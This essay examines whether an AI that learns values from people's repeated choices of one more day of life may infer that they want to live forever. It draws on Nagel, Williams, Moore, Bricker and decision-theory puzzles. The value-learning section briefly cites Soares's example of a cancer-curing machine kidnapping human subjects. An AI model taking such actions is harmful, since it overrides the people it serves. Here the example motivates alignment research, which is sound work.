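# Preferences Extended by Induction: Should an AI Infer That People Who Want One More Day Want to Live Forever?

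## The question and the ideas it needs

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky serialized the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online between 2010 and 2015. In chapter 39, eleven-year-old Harry tells the headmaster, Dumbledore, why he wants to live forever. He wants to live another day now, and tomorrow he will want another again. He concludes, "Therefore I want to live forever, proof by induction on the positive integers." Dumbledore, who is 110, disagrees. He says he would not mind reaching 150, but 200 years would be too much.

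Most people in reasonable health share Harry's attitude to tomorrow, and many of them share Dumbledore's attitude to living forever. This combination matters for artificial intelligence because engineers build systems that learn what people want from their choices, and nearly all of those choices are small and concern the near future. A system that saw someone choose one more day thousands of times might extend the pattern indefinitely, as Harry does, but it is not obvious what would justify that inference. Length of life is a convenient test case because days are easy to count and everyone has some view about having more of them.

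### How readers take Harry's argument

The novel's readers disagree about whether Harry means it. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, Cranefly, in *All of Cranefly's Comments + Replies*, reads the line as sincere. Harry is earnest in everything he says around it, and the narration then describes two cultures staring at each other across a gulf, as if Harry had expected the argument to work. Cranefly finds this odd in a character who prides himself on Bayesian reasoning, which means adjusting probabilities as evidence comes in. Each future day will bring experiences Harry cannot foresee, so to be sure he would still want another day after all of them, he would have to start from a certainty that no evidence could change.

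A reader called jmmcd replies that Harry's line is a "rhetorical device", not a joke or a literal proof. jmmcd thinks it is meant to make an old man stop thinking of death as far off and abstract, and picture the particular day on which he would welcome it, though he did not the day before. Alsadius, another reader, calls the claim that one will always want to live "utter nonsense", gives suicide as the counterexample, and remembers Yudkowsky making the same argument in his own name. Others also say that Yudkowsky has used the line in nonfiction, but they take it as rhetoric there, and Cranefly agrees that he frames it as a joke in those places.

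Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, *The Meaning That Immortality Gives to Life*, settles part of the dispute by showing that he shares Harry's hostility to death. He wrote that if a baseball bat hit everyone on the head once a week, philosophers would soon discover benefits in it. Harry makes the same argument later in chapter 39, but with truncheons once a month. The essay doesn't use induction, though, so it leaves open how much weight Yudkowsky would give the inductive argument.

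The argument also appears outside the novel, in a 2013 post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, *Arguing By Induction For an Absence of Boredom in an Ageless, Greatly Extended Healthy Life*. The post describes a row of people with meaningful lives, each of whom lives one day longer than the last, and finds no point in the row at which the extra day would stop being worth having. It then concedes that induction cannot prove conjectures about human nature. The reason depends on which kind of induction one means.

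### Two kinds of induction

Mathematical induction is a way to prove a claim about every whole number. It requires proving the first case, then proving that if the claim holds for any number, it also holds for the next. For example, induction can prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². This holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose it holds for some number *n*. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 equals (*n* + 1)², so the claim also holds for *n* + 1. It therefore holds for 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and every later sum. The algebra proves the step for every *n*, so the step doesn't depend on checking individual sums.

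Enumerative induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as inferring that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far. It can make a conclusion probable, sometimes very probable, but it cannot prove it. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 yields a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39. Those forty successes would persuade most people that the formula always yields a prime, but at *n* = 40 it yields 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

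Harry says he is using mathematical induction, but he has support only for an enumerative induction. His first case is sound, since he does want another day. He also needs the step premise, that at *every* point he will again want one more day, but he asserts this only for tomorrow. He can support the general premise only from experience. He has wanted another day on each of the roughly 4,000 days he has lived, and the people he knows have mostly done the same.

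Confusing the two kinds of induction does little harm over a few days, because both lead to the prediction that a person will want another day. But a proof by mathematical induction makes the billionth case as certain as the second, whereas a prediction from experience becomes less certain the further it extends. Suppose that on each day there is a 99.99 percent chance that a person wants another, given that they have wanted all the earlier ones. It is then almost certain that they will want tomorrow, but the chance that the wish lasts 100,000 days, or about 274 years, is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, which is roughly one in 22,000.

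The 99.99 percent figure is only an illustration, and the constant daily risk is an assumption. If the daily risks shrank quickly enough to add up to a finite sum, the chance of wanting every day without end would stay above zero. Cranefly's objection is therefore right if Harry claims proof, but too strong if he claims only decent odds. But the long-run answer depends on how the risk changes in a person's third century, and a record of ordinary human days gives almost no information about that.

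Even if the step premise were true, there would be a further gap in the argument. The premise would establish that on every day Harry will want to live one more day, but "I want to live forever" expresses a single wish, held now, about a whole life. Harry tries to fill this gap by arguing that anyone who does not want to die must want to live forever, because there is no third option. Yet Dumbledore has just described a third attitude. He would not hasten his death, nor refuse it when its time comes. A person can decline to die each day the choice comes up without wanting a life that never ends. It is harder to say whether that attitude is stable, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument from a weekly choice between living and dying gives some reason to doubt that it is.

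In Harry's argument, "forever" means a life with no last day, one that contains a day for every positive integer. Bricker (1985), in *On Living Forever*, argued that a person could conceivably want more than this. He held that a world might last beyond one endless sequence of years and into another, and that a person might survive from the first into the second. Someone who wanted to live as long as possible would then not be content with a day for every positive integer. This report uses "forever" in Harry's sense.

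### Kinds of preference

Marta, an invented person, is seventy and well. On each birthday a clinic offers her a treatment that gives her exactly one more healthy year, and she always takes it. By the time she turns eighty-five, she has accepted fifteen times. If a friend asks on any of those birthdays whether she would like to live forever, she says no and adds that living to a hundred or so would suit her.

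When Marta takes the treatment, she acts on a local preference, which is a preference about a small, near change to her current situation. Her answer to the friend expresses a whole-life preference, which she holds now between complete lives of different lengths. Economists also distinguish a revealed preference, which an observer infers from choices like Marta's fifteen acceptances, from a stated preference, which a person reports when asked, like her "no". Her reflective preference is the one she would endorse after informed and careful thought, and neither the clinic's files nor the friend's question captures it. If she thought hard about what an endless healthy life would be like, and who would share it with her, she might withdraw her "no". She might equally decide that she has been taking the treatment out of habit or fear, and choose a birthday on which to stop. Coherent extrapolated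 volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very capable AI should act on, appeals to reflective preferences.

Local and whole-life preferences differ in what they are about, while revealed and stated preferences differ in how anyone learns of them. In Marta's case the two distinctions happen to line up, because every preference she has revealed is local and every one she has stated is about her whole life. An observer who notices a conflict therefore cannot tell whether she wants different things over different spans or talks differently from the way she acts. Asking her about next year would help, as would offering her an irrevocable contract for endless life, if such a contract were possible.

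The conflict also doesn't have to be a mistake on her part. A smoker can predict that he will want each next cigarette and still not want to smoke for fifty years. Similarly, Marta may expect to say yes on every birthday and still not want, now, the life that would result. Or her "no" may be a careless reply to a strange question, and her birthday answers may be the better guide to what she wants. The story so far doesn't give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

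### Value learning and utility functions

Value learning methods let an AI system infer what people value, so that programmers do not have to write the values in by hand. Soares (2015) explained why such methods would be useful in *The Value Learning Problem*. A powerful machine with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap human subjects for its experiments, because its goal does not rule this out and programmers cannot list in advance everything it should rule out. Programmers cannot write down rules for recognizing a cat in a video either, but they can train a system on examples. Soares considered doing the same with outcomes, labeling some as good and others as bad and letting the system generalize. He called this inductive value learning, and the induction is enumerative because the system generalizes from individual examples.

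Current training methods for language models mostly rely on preferences. People or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they favor. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes these methods for letting preferences stand in for values and for treating preferences as uniform and static. The second criticism applies to Marta's case, because a learner that models her as having a fixed preference for one more year assumes the step premise before it has any evidence of what she wants on each birthday.

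A learner usually constructs a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) describes how AI researchers took utility functions from economics, along with the assumptions that people act roughly so as to maximize expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability), that a utility function can represent their preferences, and that their preferences adequately represent their values. Even if all of these assumptions held for Marta, her choices would not determine her utility function. Her fifteen acceptances fit a function that equals the number of years she lives, but they also fit one that rises until age 150 and falls afterward. These two functions disagree about whether she would prefer to live forever.

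A utility function also leaves out reasons. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. A utility function can assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it cannot record that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid the flu. He proposes computing the value of an outcome as its worth in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. If avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, then being vaccinated is worth 8. For Marta, the calculation would depend on why she wants another year. If she takes the treatment at seventy-eight in order to see a granddaughter finish school, a plain utility function records only that she prefers living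 to seventy-nine over living to seventy-eight. A learner that knew the reason could use it to help predict her answer at three hundred.

The AI would have to predict that answer. It could not learn it by watching people, because nobody has ever chosen between living two hundred years and living two thousand. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, since people care about many outcomes toward which they have never had occasion to show any attitude. For example, he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. The philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people meet in real life.

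This hardly matters for a system that picks the next song. De Font-Reaulx argues that the problem grows with the range of outcomes a system can affect. A system that could steer medical research or carry out plans lasting centuries would make some lifespans more likely than others whatever it did, so it would need some estimate of how people value them. A bad estimate would also do more harm. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimizing for only some of the variables in a situation will often set the rest to extreme values. If a system had learned from Marta only about the number of years she wants, her friendships, her independence and her interest in things would be among the variables it was not optimizing for.

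### The question

If a person accepts every small extension of life that comes up, what may a learner conclude about their preferences among lives far longer than anyone has lived, and what further evidence or assumption would justify that conclusion? Harry's "therefore" combines claims that need separate support, because a reader could accept the first and reject the rest. The first is a prediction that the person will keep accepting extensions. The second is that they prefer, now and as a whole, the life those acceptances would produce. An AI system that acted on the inferred preference would need a third, that this preference should prevail even where the person has said no.

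The same form of argument applies to things other than death. Few people would refuse another hundred dollars, however much they already had, but it is not clear that they want unlimited wealth, or that a financial assistant trained on their choices should pursue it for them. If voters and their descendants chose 2 percent economic growth over none every year for a thousand years, the economy would end up about 400 million times its present size. Hardly anyone has an opinion on whether that would be good. Cranefly hints at this parallel by comparing Harry's view to "the ideology of the cancer cell", a phrase the American writer Edward Abbey used to criticize growth for its own sake. The cases differ in that a person can leave the extra hundred dollars untouched in an account, but can only have an extra year by living through it.

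## Nagel's weekly choice between living and dying

Nagel (1986) made an argument much like Harry's in *The View from Nowhere*, a work of academic philosophy published a generation before Yudkowsky's novel. He took death to be the final end of a person and called it "a great curse", bearable only for someone who knew that dying would prevent something worse. Such cases aside, he said he would always choose to live another week if the only alternative were to die within five minutes. He concluded, "by a version of mathematical induction", that he would be "glad to live forever".

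Nagel had been more tentative in an earlier essay on death. In a passage that Noonan, in *The Life-Value of Death*, quotes, he wrote that *if* there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have, a bad end may await us all. The weekly choice is an argument for dropping the "if". Nagel left some of its steps unstated. In full, it is:

1. At the start of any week, if I could choose between living for another week and dying in five minutes, I would choose the week.
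2. Therefore, if I had this choice every week from now on, I would be alive in every future week.
3. A life that includes every future week never ends.
4. Therefore, I would be glad to live forever.

The move from the first line to the second is a proper mathematical induction, as long as nothing except Nagel's own choice can kill him. He is alive this week. If he is alive at the start of any week, he chooses to live and so reaches the start of the next. He is therefore alive at the start of every week. Harry couldn't argue this way because he had vouched only for tomorrow, whereas Nagel explicitly asserts the step premise by saying "always". The third line is also sound, since an endless life, in Harry's sense, has no last week. The argument could therefore fail only at the step premise or in the move from what Nagel would choose each week to what he would be glad of.

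### Would he always choose the week?

Nagel has a reason for the step premise besides his record of past weeks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that death is always an evil because continued life always makes good things accessible. If that is true at every age, it supports the premise at every age, which no record of past weeks could do. But people can stop caring for good things that are still accessible to them, and the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would end up bored with everything.

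Nagel also allows that he would accept death to prevent a greater evil, and this exception matters more than it seems to. Suppose that in week 3,000 he falls into an agony that only death can end. He then chooses to die, however good week 3,001 would have been for someone who reached it. An induction stops at the first number for which the step fails, so the argument can show at most that he would keep himself alive forever if no such week ever came. That is a large assumption to make about an endless life.

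"I would always choose" is also ambiguous. It could be a forecast of what Nagel will choose in week 50,000, roughly 960 years from now. To make that forecast, he needs evidence about a man with centuries more experience than anyone has ever had. It could also be a judgment he makes now, imagining himself in that week. He is much better placed to make that judgment, but the older man might disagree with it.

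The alternative of dying in five minutes creates another difficulty. Almost anyone in good health would give up a great deal to avoid it, but only partly for the extra week of life. They would also escape the terror of an immediate death and gain time to say goodbye. To separate these motives, one could ask a person today whether they would rather die on May 3, 2090 or on May 10, 2090. The gain is still one week, but death is not imminent. A person who has no preference between those dates may still choose the week every time death is five minutes away. Their weekly choices would then be evidence that they dread imminent death, and only weak evidence that they value longer lives over shorter ones.

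### Never wanting to die, and wanting never to die

The philosopher A. W. Moore argued in a newspaper column, *The thought police* (1999), that the conclusion does not follow even if the step premise is true. In his view, it follows from the premise that a person's repeated choices would keep them alive forever, but not that they would ever choose to live forever, let alone be glad to. Moore wrote, "I might never want to die, without wanting never to die." A person might be appalled at the prospect of living forever and still, in any given week, not want the next five minutes to be their last.

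A parent's feelings about a child have the same structure. Every September a mother may want her youngest son to stay at home for one more year, yet be dismayed at the thought of him never leaving. Nagel's argument has the same gap as Harry's, between a series of local preferences and a single preference about a whole life.

Moore had his own reason for thinking that people might combine these attitudes. He suggested that death is bad because it takes away opportunities to create and discover meaning, and that mortality gives life the structure that makes meaning possible. If both are true, death destroys something that could not exist without it, which Moore called one of the great tragedies of human existence. Many people will doubt that meaning depends on mortality, but they can still accept his objection to Nagel, which requires only that someone could hold both attitudes without contradiction.

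The American philosopher John Martin Fischer, who defends immortality against Williams, accepts the inference that Moore rejects. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he says that he would take the extra week every week, and that this is "equivalent to choosing to live forever". Yet he ends by asking for at least a few million years, after which he will see how it goes. That is a sensible wish, but it is for a very long life with the right to stop. The weekly choice would give him that, while a guarantee of endless life would take away his right to stop.

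Moore (2019), in *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?*, imagines an elixir that would let someone live forever as a healthy twenty-year-old, with immortal loved ones or a fresh supply of new ones, as they prefer. Unlike Nagel's offer, which commits a person to only seven days, the elixir takes away the option of dying later, because it is irreversible and rules out suicide. Someone who wants to keep that option could therefore consistently accept every weekly offer and refuse the elixir. Their refusal wouldn't prove that they think an endless life would be bad, since they may only want insurance in case it turns out to be.

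However, at least one critic of Nagel has called his induction premise implausible and argued that a repeated choice might well be less desirable than a single one. A person with a weekly choice has to consider dying every Monday, and could choose death on one very bad Monday. Suppose that passing despair would lead someone to do so on one Monday in 100,000, though they would have been glad of all the weeks that followed. On average they would live for about 1,900 years. A single irrevocable choice to live would have protected them from that mood, but it would also have trapped them if life became unbearable. The same critic points out that Nagel's scenario resembles the play by Karel Čapek from which Williams took his main example. Its heroine must also choose again, because her elixir wears off after three hundred years.

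### From every finite length to a life without end

So far, Moore's combination has depended on a difference in viewpoint between someone inside a particular week and someone looking at a life as a whole. But a person with a single, unchanging ranking of whole lives could also have it. Suppose they value a life that lasts *n* more weeks at *n* and a life that never ends at 0. Whatever finite number of weeks they consider, they prefer one more, but they also prefer a single week to living forever.

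This ranking may be odd, but it contains no contradiction. Mathematical induction proves that something is true of every whole number, and "forever" is not a whole number. For example, the number 1 is finite, and adding 1 to a finite number gives another finite number, so every whole number is finite. It does not follow that there are finitely many whole numbers. Similarly, a longer finite life may always be better than a shorter one, even if an endless life would not be better still.

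The induction about survival avoids this problem. If Nagel is alive in every future week, he lives forever, because that is what living forever means. The problem arises only for claims about how good a life is, because the values of finite lives do not determine the value of an endless one.

This ranking is wrong if a life is worth the sum of what its weeks are worth and every week has positive value. An endless life could be identical to a life of a million years for the first million years and then continue, so it could not be worth less. Someone can accept the sudden drop to 0 only if they think that the value of a life depends partly on its overall shape, or that knowing it will never end would spoil the weeks themselves. Moore's view about mortality and meaning would justify such a drop. Nagel could reject that view, but he would have to give reasons, and the induction does not supply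 any.

### The wine and the apple

Decision theorists have studied other cases in which each step is an improvement but taking all the steps is a disaster. The philosopher John Pollock described one of the simplest in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. On any day, its owner has a reason to wait because the wine will be better tomorrow, but an owner who always waits never tastes it.

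A person enjoys the weeks of their life as they go along, whereas the wine's owner gets nothing from it until they open it. This makes it obvious why waiting forever to open the wine is worthless, but much less obvious why living forever would be. Pollock's puzzle shows that an endless series of improvements can end badly, but not whether extra weeks of life form such a series.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a case in which the chooser does enjoy each step. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She gets to eat what she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden. She suffers no penalty for taking any finite number. She wants most to stay in the Garden and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible.

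Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time, starting with the first. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, this one gives her more apple without getting her expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, God will expel her anyway, and she may as well have the extra piece. So she should take it either way. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her from the Garden.

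Arntzenius and his coauthors treat two versions of the case differently. In one, Eve settles everything in a single decision, and Satan's advice is bad. When there are finitely many combinations to choose from, one must be at least as good as all the rest, and it will include every piece that is better to take than to leave. But with infinitely many, there may be no best one. Eve has no best option, because any finite helping would be better with one more piece. She should choose some large finite number of pieces and accept that a larger number would have been better.

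They apply the same reasoning to length of life. Suppose God lets a person live for any finite number of years they name. If the person's utility rises with length but never passes a ceiling, they can get close to the ceiling by naming a very large number. If it rises in proportion to length, this no longer works, because for any number they name, some larger number would be better by as much as they like. We can say only that asking for two years is better than asking for one, three is better than two, and so on. The offer excludes endless life, so this ranking doesn't show where living forever would belong in it.

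In the other version, Eve decides on the pieces one after another, and what she should do depends on her control over her later choices. If she can irrevocably commit herself to a finite number of pieces, such as the first million, and no more, she should make some such commitment. If she cannot, resolving to stop will not help, because once she has eaten a million pieces she will have every reason to eat the next. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is also sure that none of her choices will influence later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. In their view, she loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes this defense, arguing that it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should probably reject it.

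Eve can refuse one piece of apple and take the next, but someone who chooses to die gets no more offers. This difference affects what to infer from the weekly choices. The person who values each finite life by its length and an endless one at 0 does better by continuing this week than by stopping now if she stops at some later time, but worse if she never stops. So it makes sense for her to choose another week only while she expects to stop eventually. She could expect this every week, keep postponing, and live forever, and an observer would see her make the same choices as Nagel.

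### Wanting no last year, and wanting as many years as possible

Bricker asked what makes someone want to live forever and found two different wants in himself. He wanted his life to have no last year, and he wanted it to contain as many years as possible. He argued that a person could want even more than one endless sequence of years, which on his view would satisfy only the first want.

Nagel wants his life to have no last year because, looking at it "from within", he never wants to be at the end of it and always wants to have something to look forward to. He wants as many years as possible because, looking at his life "from without", he judges that a longer life is better as long as the added years are themselves worth living. Both wants depend on his keeping his wits and having a fair balance of pleasure over pain.

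Bricker uses Thai food to show that a person can want never to have a last one of something without being sure of wanting as much of it as there could be. He wants to eat Thai food this week, next week, the week after, "and so on", and he is sure that he never wants to be eating his last Thai dinner. He is less sure whether he would mind if there were no more Thai food after the first endless sequence of years. He has no such doubt about life itself and wants as much of it as there could be. He adds that he speaks only for himself and does not call people irrational if they don't want this.

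The weekly choice tests the view from within. Someone who rejects death every week never wants to be at the end, which is Bricker's reason for wanting no last year. But Moore's objection applies to Bricker as much as to Nagel. Bricker's other reason, that longer lives are better, avoids this objection because it is a judgment about whole lives. People can decide whether they find that judgment convincing without using induction.

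Bricker's account of "as long as possible" creates a further problem for adding up wants. He thinks that a life could always be longer than any given number of years, even an infinite number, so no possible life is the longest. He compares himself to someone he knew who wanted to memorize as many digits of pi as possible. She had an endless series of wishes, to memorize more than ten digits, more than a hundred, more than a thousand, and so on, each of which she could in principle fulfill, rather than one impossible wish to memorize more digits than any number. Bricker says that his wish to live as long as possible is a series like that, and he notes that this works only if a person can want each of several things without wanting all of them together.

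If he is right about that, Nagel has a problem even if all his weekly wants exist now. Nagel could want to live through week 1, through week 2, and through every later week without wanting the life that includes them all. His case is less extreme than the digits of pi, because an endless life is at least conceivable and all his wants could be fulfilled together without contradiction. He may well want the combination itself, but his separate wants do not guarantee that he does.

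### The self-torturer

Trouble can also arise with a finite number of steps, as in a case from *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Quinn, 1990), which *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes in full. A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are so small that he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, or leave it where it is. He can never turn it back. At the start of each week he may try any of the settings before the dial returns to its place, so he knows how the higher settings feel.

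Every week the man has a good reason to turn the dial, since he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. If he turns it a thousand times, he will have ten million dollars and be in such constant pain that he would give back all the money to have the device switched off. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. His preferences are therefore not transitive, since transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

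Philosophers broadly agree that he should turn the dial for a while and then stop, but they disagree about why it is a mistake to go on to the end. Quinn thinks he should choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset and keep to it. White objects that this doesn't explain the mistake of a man who never makes a plan, assumes he will stop in time, and doesn't. That man has clearly blundered, even though he has broken no resolution. According to White, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman hold that the man has a vague goal, a life reasonably free of pain, which no particular turn of the dial defeats. They locate his mistake in the whole pattern of turns, even if no single turn is irrational. White himself proposes that the man should be guided by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt, whether or not he adopted one.

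Tenenbaum and Raffman's answer conflicts with what Arntzenius and his coauthors say about infinite cases. The latter argue that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, so a pattern of choices can't be irrational if every choice in it is rational. The self-torturer is a problem for that position, because it is hard to believe that he made no error when he knowingly ruined his life for money he would gladly return. But one could reply that some of his individual choices must have been worse than they looked.

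Choosing another week of life would closely resemble the self-torturer's choice if each week left a person very slightly weaker, more forgetful or less interested in things than the week before. No single week would make a noticeable difference, but the person might still end up in a condition they would have rejected at the start. If health and interest held steady, there would be no growing harm to match the rising current. Nagel's chooser can also decline the next week if life becomes unbearable, whereas the self-torturer can only stop making things worse. Moore's elixir is more like the dial in that respect, because it allows no exit.

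The case also weakens a common argument about longevity. The Fight Aging! post about a row of people, each living one day longer than the last, relied on there being no point at which the extra day stops being worth having. The self-torturer cannot find the setting at which one more turn becomes a bad idea either, but that does not show that every setting is acceptable. When Marta says that living to a hundred or so would suit her, she may be unable to name the week at which she would have had enough, but this is no evidence that she wants to live to a thousand.

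### Repairing the argument

Nagel's argument can survive these objections in a modified form. The change is to replace his future weekly choices with preferences that he has now between complete lives, and to state openly that they are transitive:

1. For every whole number *n*, I now prefer a life that lasts *n* + 1 more weeks to one that lasts *n* more weeks.
2. My preferences between these lives are transitive.
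3. Therefore, of any two finite lives, I now prefer the longer.

This argument is valid. If a person prefers 2 weeks to 1 and 3 weeks to 2, transitivity gives them a preference for 3 over 1, and induction extends the result to any two whole numbers of weeks. Eighty years is about 4,170 weeks and a thousand years is about 52,180, so some 48,000 small preferences together imply one large preference for the thousand years. Moore's objection no longer applies, because all of the preferences belong to the same person at the same time and concern whole lives. The self-torturer is not a counterexample either, since he violates the second premise. But his case does show that the premise needs a defense, particularly if the added weeks get slightly worse over time.

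The conclusion covers every finite length, even a billion years, but not an endless life. A person who valued each finite life by its length and an endless life at 0 would satisfy both premises. To rule this out, Nagel would need to add that if each longer finite life is better than the one before, an endless life is better than all of them. Someone has a reason to accept this if they think that a life is worth the sum of its weeks and that every week is worth something, but not if they think that a life needs an ending.

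The repaired argument also gives only the order of a person's preferences, not their strength. A person might prefer ten thousand years to a thousand and still refuse to take a one percent risk of dying tomorrow to get the ten thousand. Another person with the same order of preference might accept a fifty percent risk.

Its first premise is much harder to establish than Nagel's starting point. Anyone can tell that they would rather live another week than die in five minutes. Few people have compared a life of 900 years with one that is a week longer, and Marta, who says that a hundred years or so would be enough, seems to reject some of the comparisons the premise requires. The best support for it is a general judgment like Bricker's, that a longer life is better whenever the added time is worth living. But someone who lost interest in everything in their fourth century could accept Bricker's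 principle and still have no reason to want a fifth.

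## The Makropulos case and whether the wish to go on would last

Nagel's induction works only if people would go on wanting more life no matter how much they had already had. Bernard Williams argued that they would not in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality*, which takes its title and main example from a play by Karel Čapek.

The heroine, Elina Makropulos, is a singer whose father was physician to Emperor Rudolf II and tried an elixir of life on her. She has lived ever since under a series of names with the initials E.M. In Williams's telling, she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality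 and Boredom*, point out that she is 337 in the play, with the body of a woman of 37, and that Williams was 42 when he gave the lecture on which he based the essay. San Francisco Opera (2020) describes her death as Janáček's most important invention, so that detail comes from his opera rather than the play.

Shortly before she refuses the elixir, Elina is trying hard to get it. In the synopsis on leosjanacek.eu, she spends a night with a man named Prus in return for an envelope containing the formula. Someone who had watched her since birth would have a record of about 123,000 days, and she would have seemed to want more life until almost the last of them. But Elina is fictional, so her story is not evidence of how real people would react. Williams therefore needed an argument that her decline was not unique to her.

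### Wanting to live, and wanting things if one lives

Williams began by distinguishing desires that depend on assuming one will be alive from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a novel or see their children grow up. He identified categorical desires by imagining a man who seriously considers suicide and decides against it. The desire that leads him to go on living cannot depend on his assuming that he will be alive, because that is what he is deciding.

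A conditional desire depends on the assumption that one will go on living, as when people want food, shelter and medical care given that they are going to live. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin observe that someone can want pain medication while also wanting their life to end. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, a desire that gives one no reason to live that long.

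Most daily choices fit either kind of desire. Suppose two men of eighty, Anton and Josef, collect the same blood pressure tablets every month. Anton takes his because he wants to finish restoring a boat. Josef has nothing he wants to live for and would not mind dying in his sleep, but fears that a stroke would leave him unable to speak. Their pharmacy records are identical, and their grocery bills might be too. A learner that counted each tablet as evidence of a wish for a longer life would be right about Anton but wrong about Josef.

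Marta's birthday treatment is better evidence, because it only gives her another year. If she takes it, she probably has some categorical desire, although she might only be afraid of dying. But we can't tell from her acceptance what the desire is or how long it will last. If she wants to see her granddaughter finish school, she will have what she wanted within a few years. The step premise is true of her only if she has a categorical desire that never runs out or keeps forming new ones forever.

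Harry might reply that he simply wants to live. But Williams thought that once a person is seriously asking whether to go on, a bare desire to stay alive needs support from a desire for something else.

### Williams's dilemma

Williams set two conditions for an endless life that someone could have reason to want now. The person who lives it must really be them, and its later stages must offer some hope of satisfying the desires they have now. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument that no human life could meet both conditions forever. In outline, it is:

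1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire they now have.
2. They will then either become intolerably bored or acquire new and different categorical desires.
3. If they become bored, they will have no reason to go on.
4. If their desires are entirely new, they have no reason now to want that future.
5. Therefore, there is a time beyond which they now have no reason to live.

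Elina grew bored. Her character stayed the same, and Williams thought that everything that could "make sense to one woman of a certain character" had already happened to her. Gorman explains that she could not just take up a new hobby, because although the world may offer endless pursuits, people can take a real interest only in those that connect with who they already are. If Elina took up oil painting only to have a reason to live, she would value it only as a means, like an airline passenger who cares about finding his seat only because he wants to get to London. Her boredom would also differ from the ordinary kind. A mathematician who is sick of numbers after seven hours will probably enjoy them again tomorrow, but Elina has used up everything that could interest her.

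The alternative is to change. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagined a twenty-year-old with an illness that will kill them within five years. A cure would give them about sixty more years, which they can expect to be happy, but it would also reverse their tastes, end their closest friendships and give them plans that now seem bizarre to them. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate to take the cure or refuse it. If that is right, people do not always want a future that they would enjoy.

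Boredom and change undermine different parts of the inductive argument. If Elina becomes bored, the step premise is false, because a day comes when she does not want another. If she changes, the premise may be true. She might want one more day as much at five thousand as she did at fifty, but for the sake of things that mean nothing to her at fifty. An observer who predicted that she would accept every extension would be right, but would have no grounds for saying that she already wants the life that results. If Williams is right, the inference from past days to a wish to live forever fails for everyone, though not always because people stop wanting another day.

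Critics reply that people already live through changes of this kind. Sophie-Grace Chappell, whom Pereira and Timmerman discuss, says that projects need not all end at once and can "overlap like the threads in a rope". A woman of thirty would then be continuously connected to herself at a thousand. David Benatar objects that Williams's reasoning would leave small children with no reason to grow up. Pereira and Timmerman mention that one of them wanted to be a professional soccer player as a child and had no idea what being a philosopher involved, but it would be absurd to say that this child had no reason to live to adulthood.

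Benatar's objection is strong against what Williams says about reasons, but it helps less with inferring preferences, because nobody could have learned from the child's choices that he wanted a life in philosophy. Gradual change isn't always reassuring, either. Pereira and Timmerman argue against Chappell by citing Marya Schechtman's earlier remark that a person can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. Their examples are gradually turning into a political extremist and becoming obsessed with golf. Like the self-torturer, a person might accept each next change but would have rejected the final result at the start.

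### Pleasures that do not wear out

John Martin Fischer thinks Elina's boredom was avoidable. He and Mitchell-Yellin find it implausible that three hundred years would exhaust anyone's reasons to live. Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people want only once or a few times, from repeatable ones. A climber who has reached the top of Everest may not want to do it again, but people do not give up music, good food or sex after one satisfying experience. They may tire of a favorite song if they play it on a loop, but not if they leave enough time between hearings. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years.

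Lamont's example shows that a desire can survive repetition. But Pereira and Timmerman use the desire for water as a standard example of a conditional desire. Lamont wanted water because he was alive and thirsty, and he presumably did not stay alive in order to drink the next glass. Gorman makes a related, more general objection that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure, so pleasures cannot prevent it merely by being repeatable.

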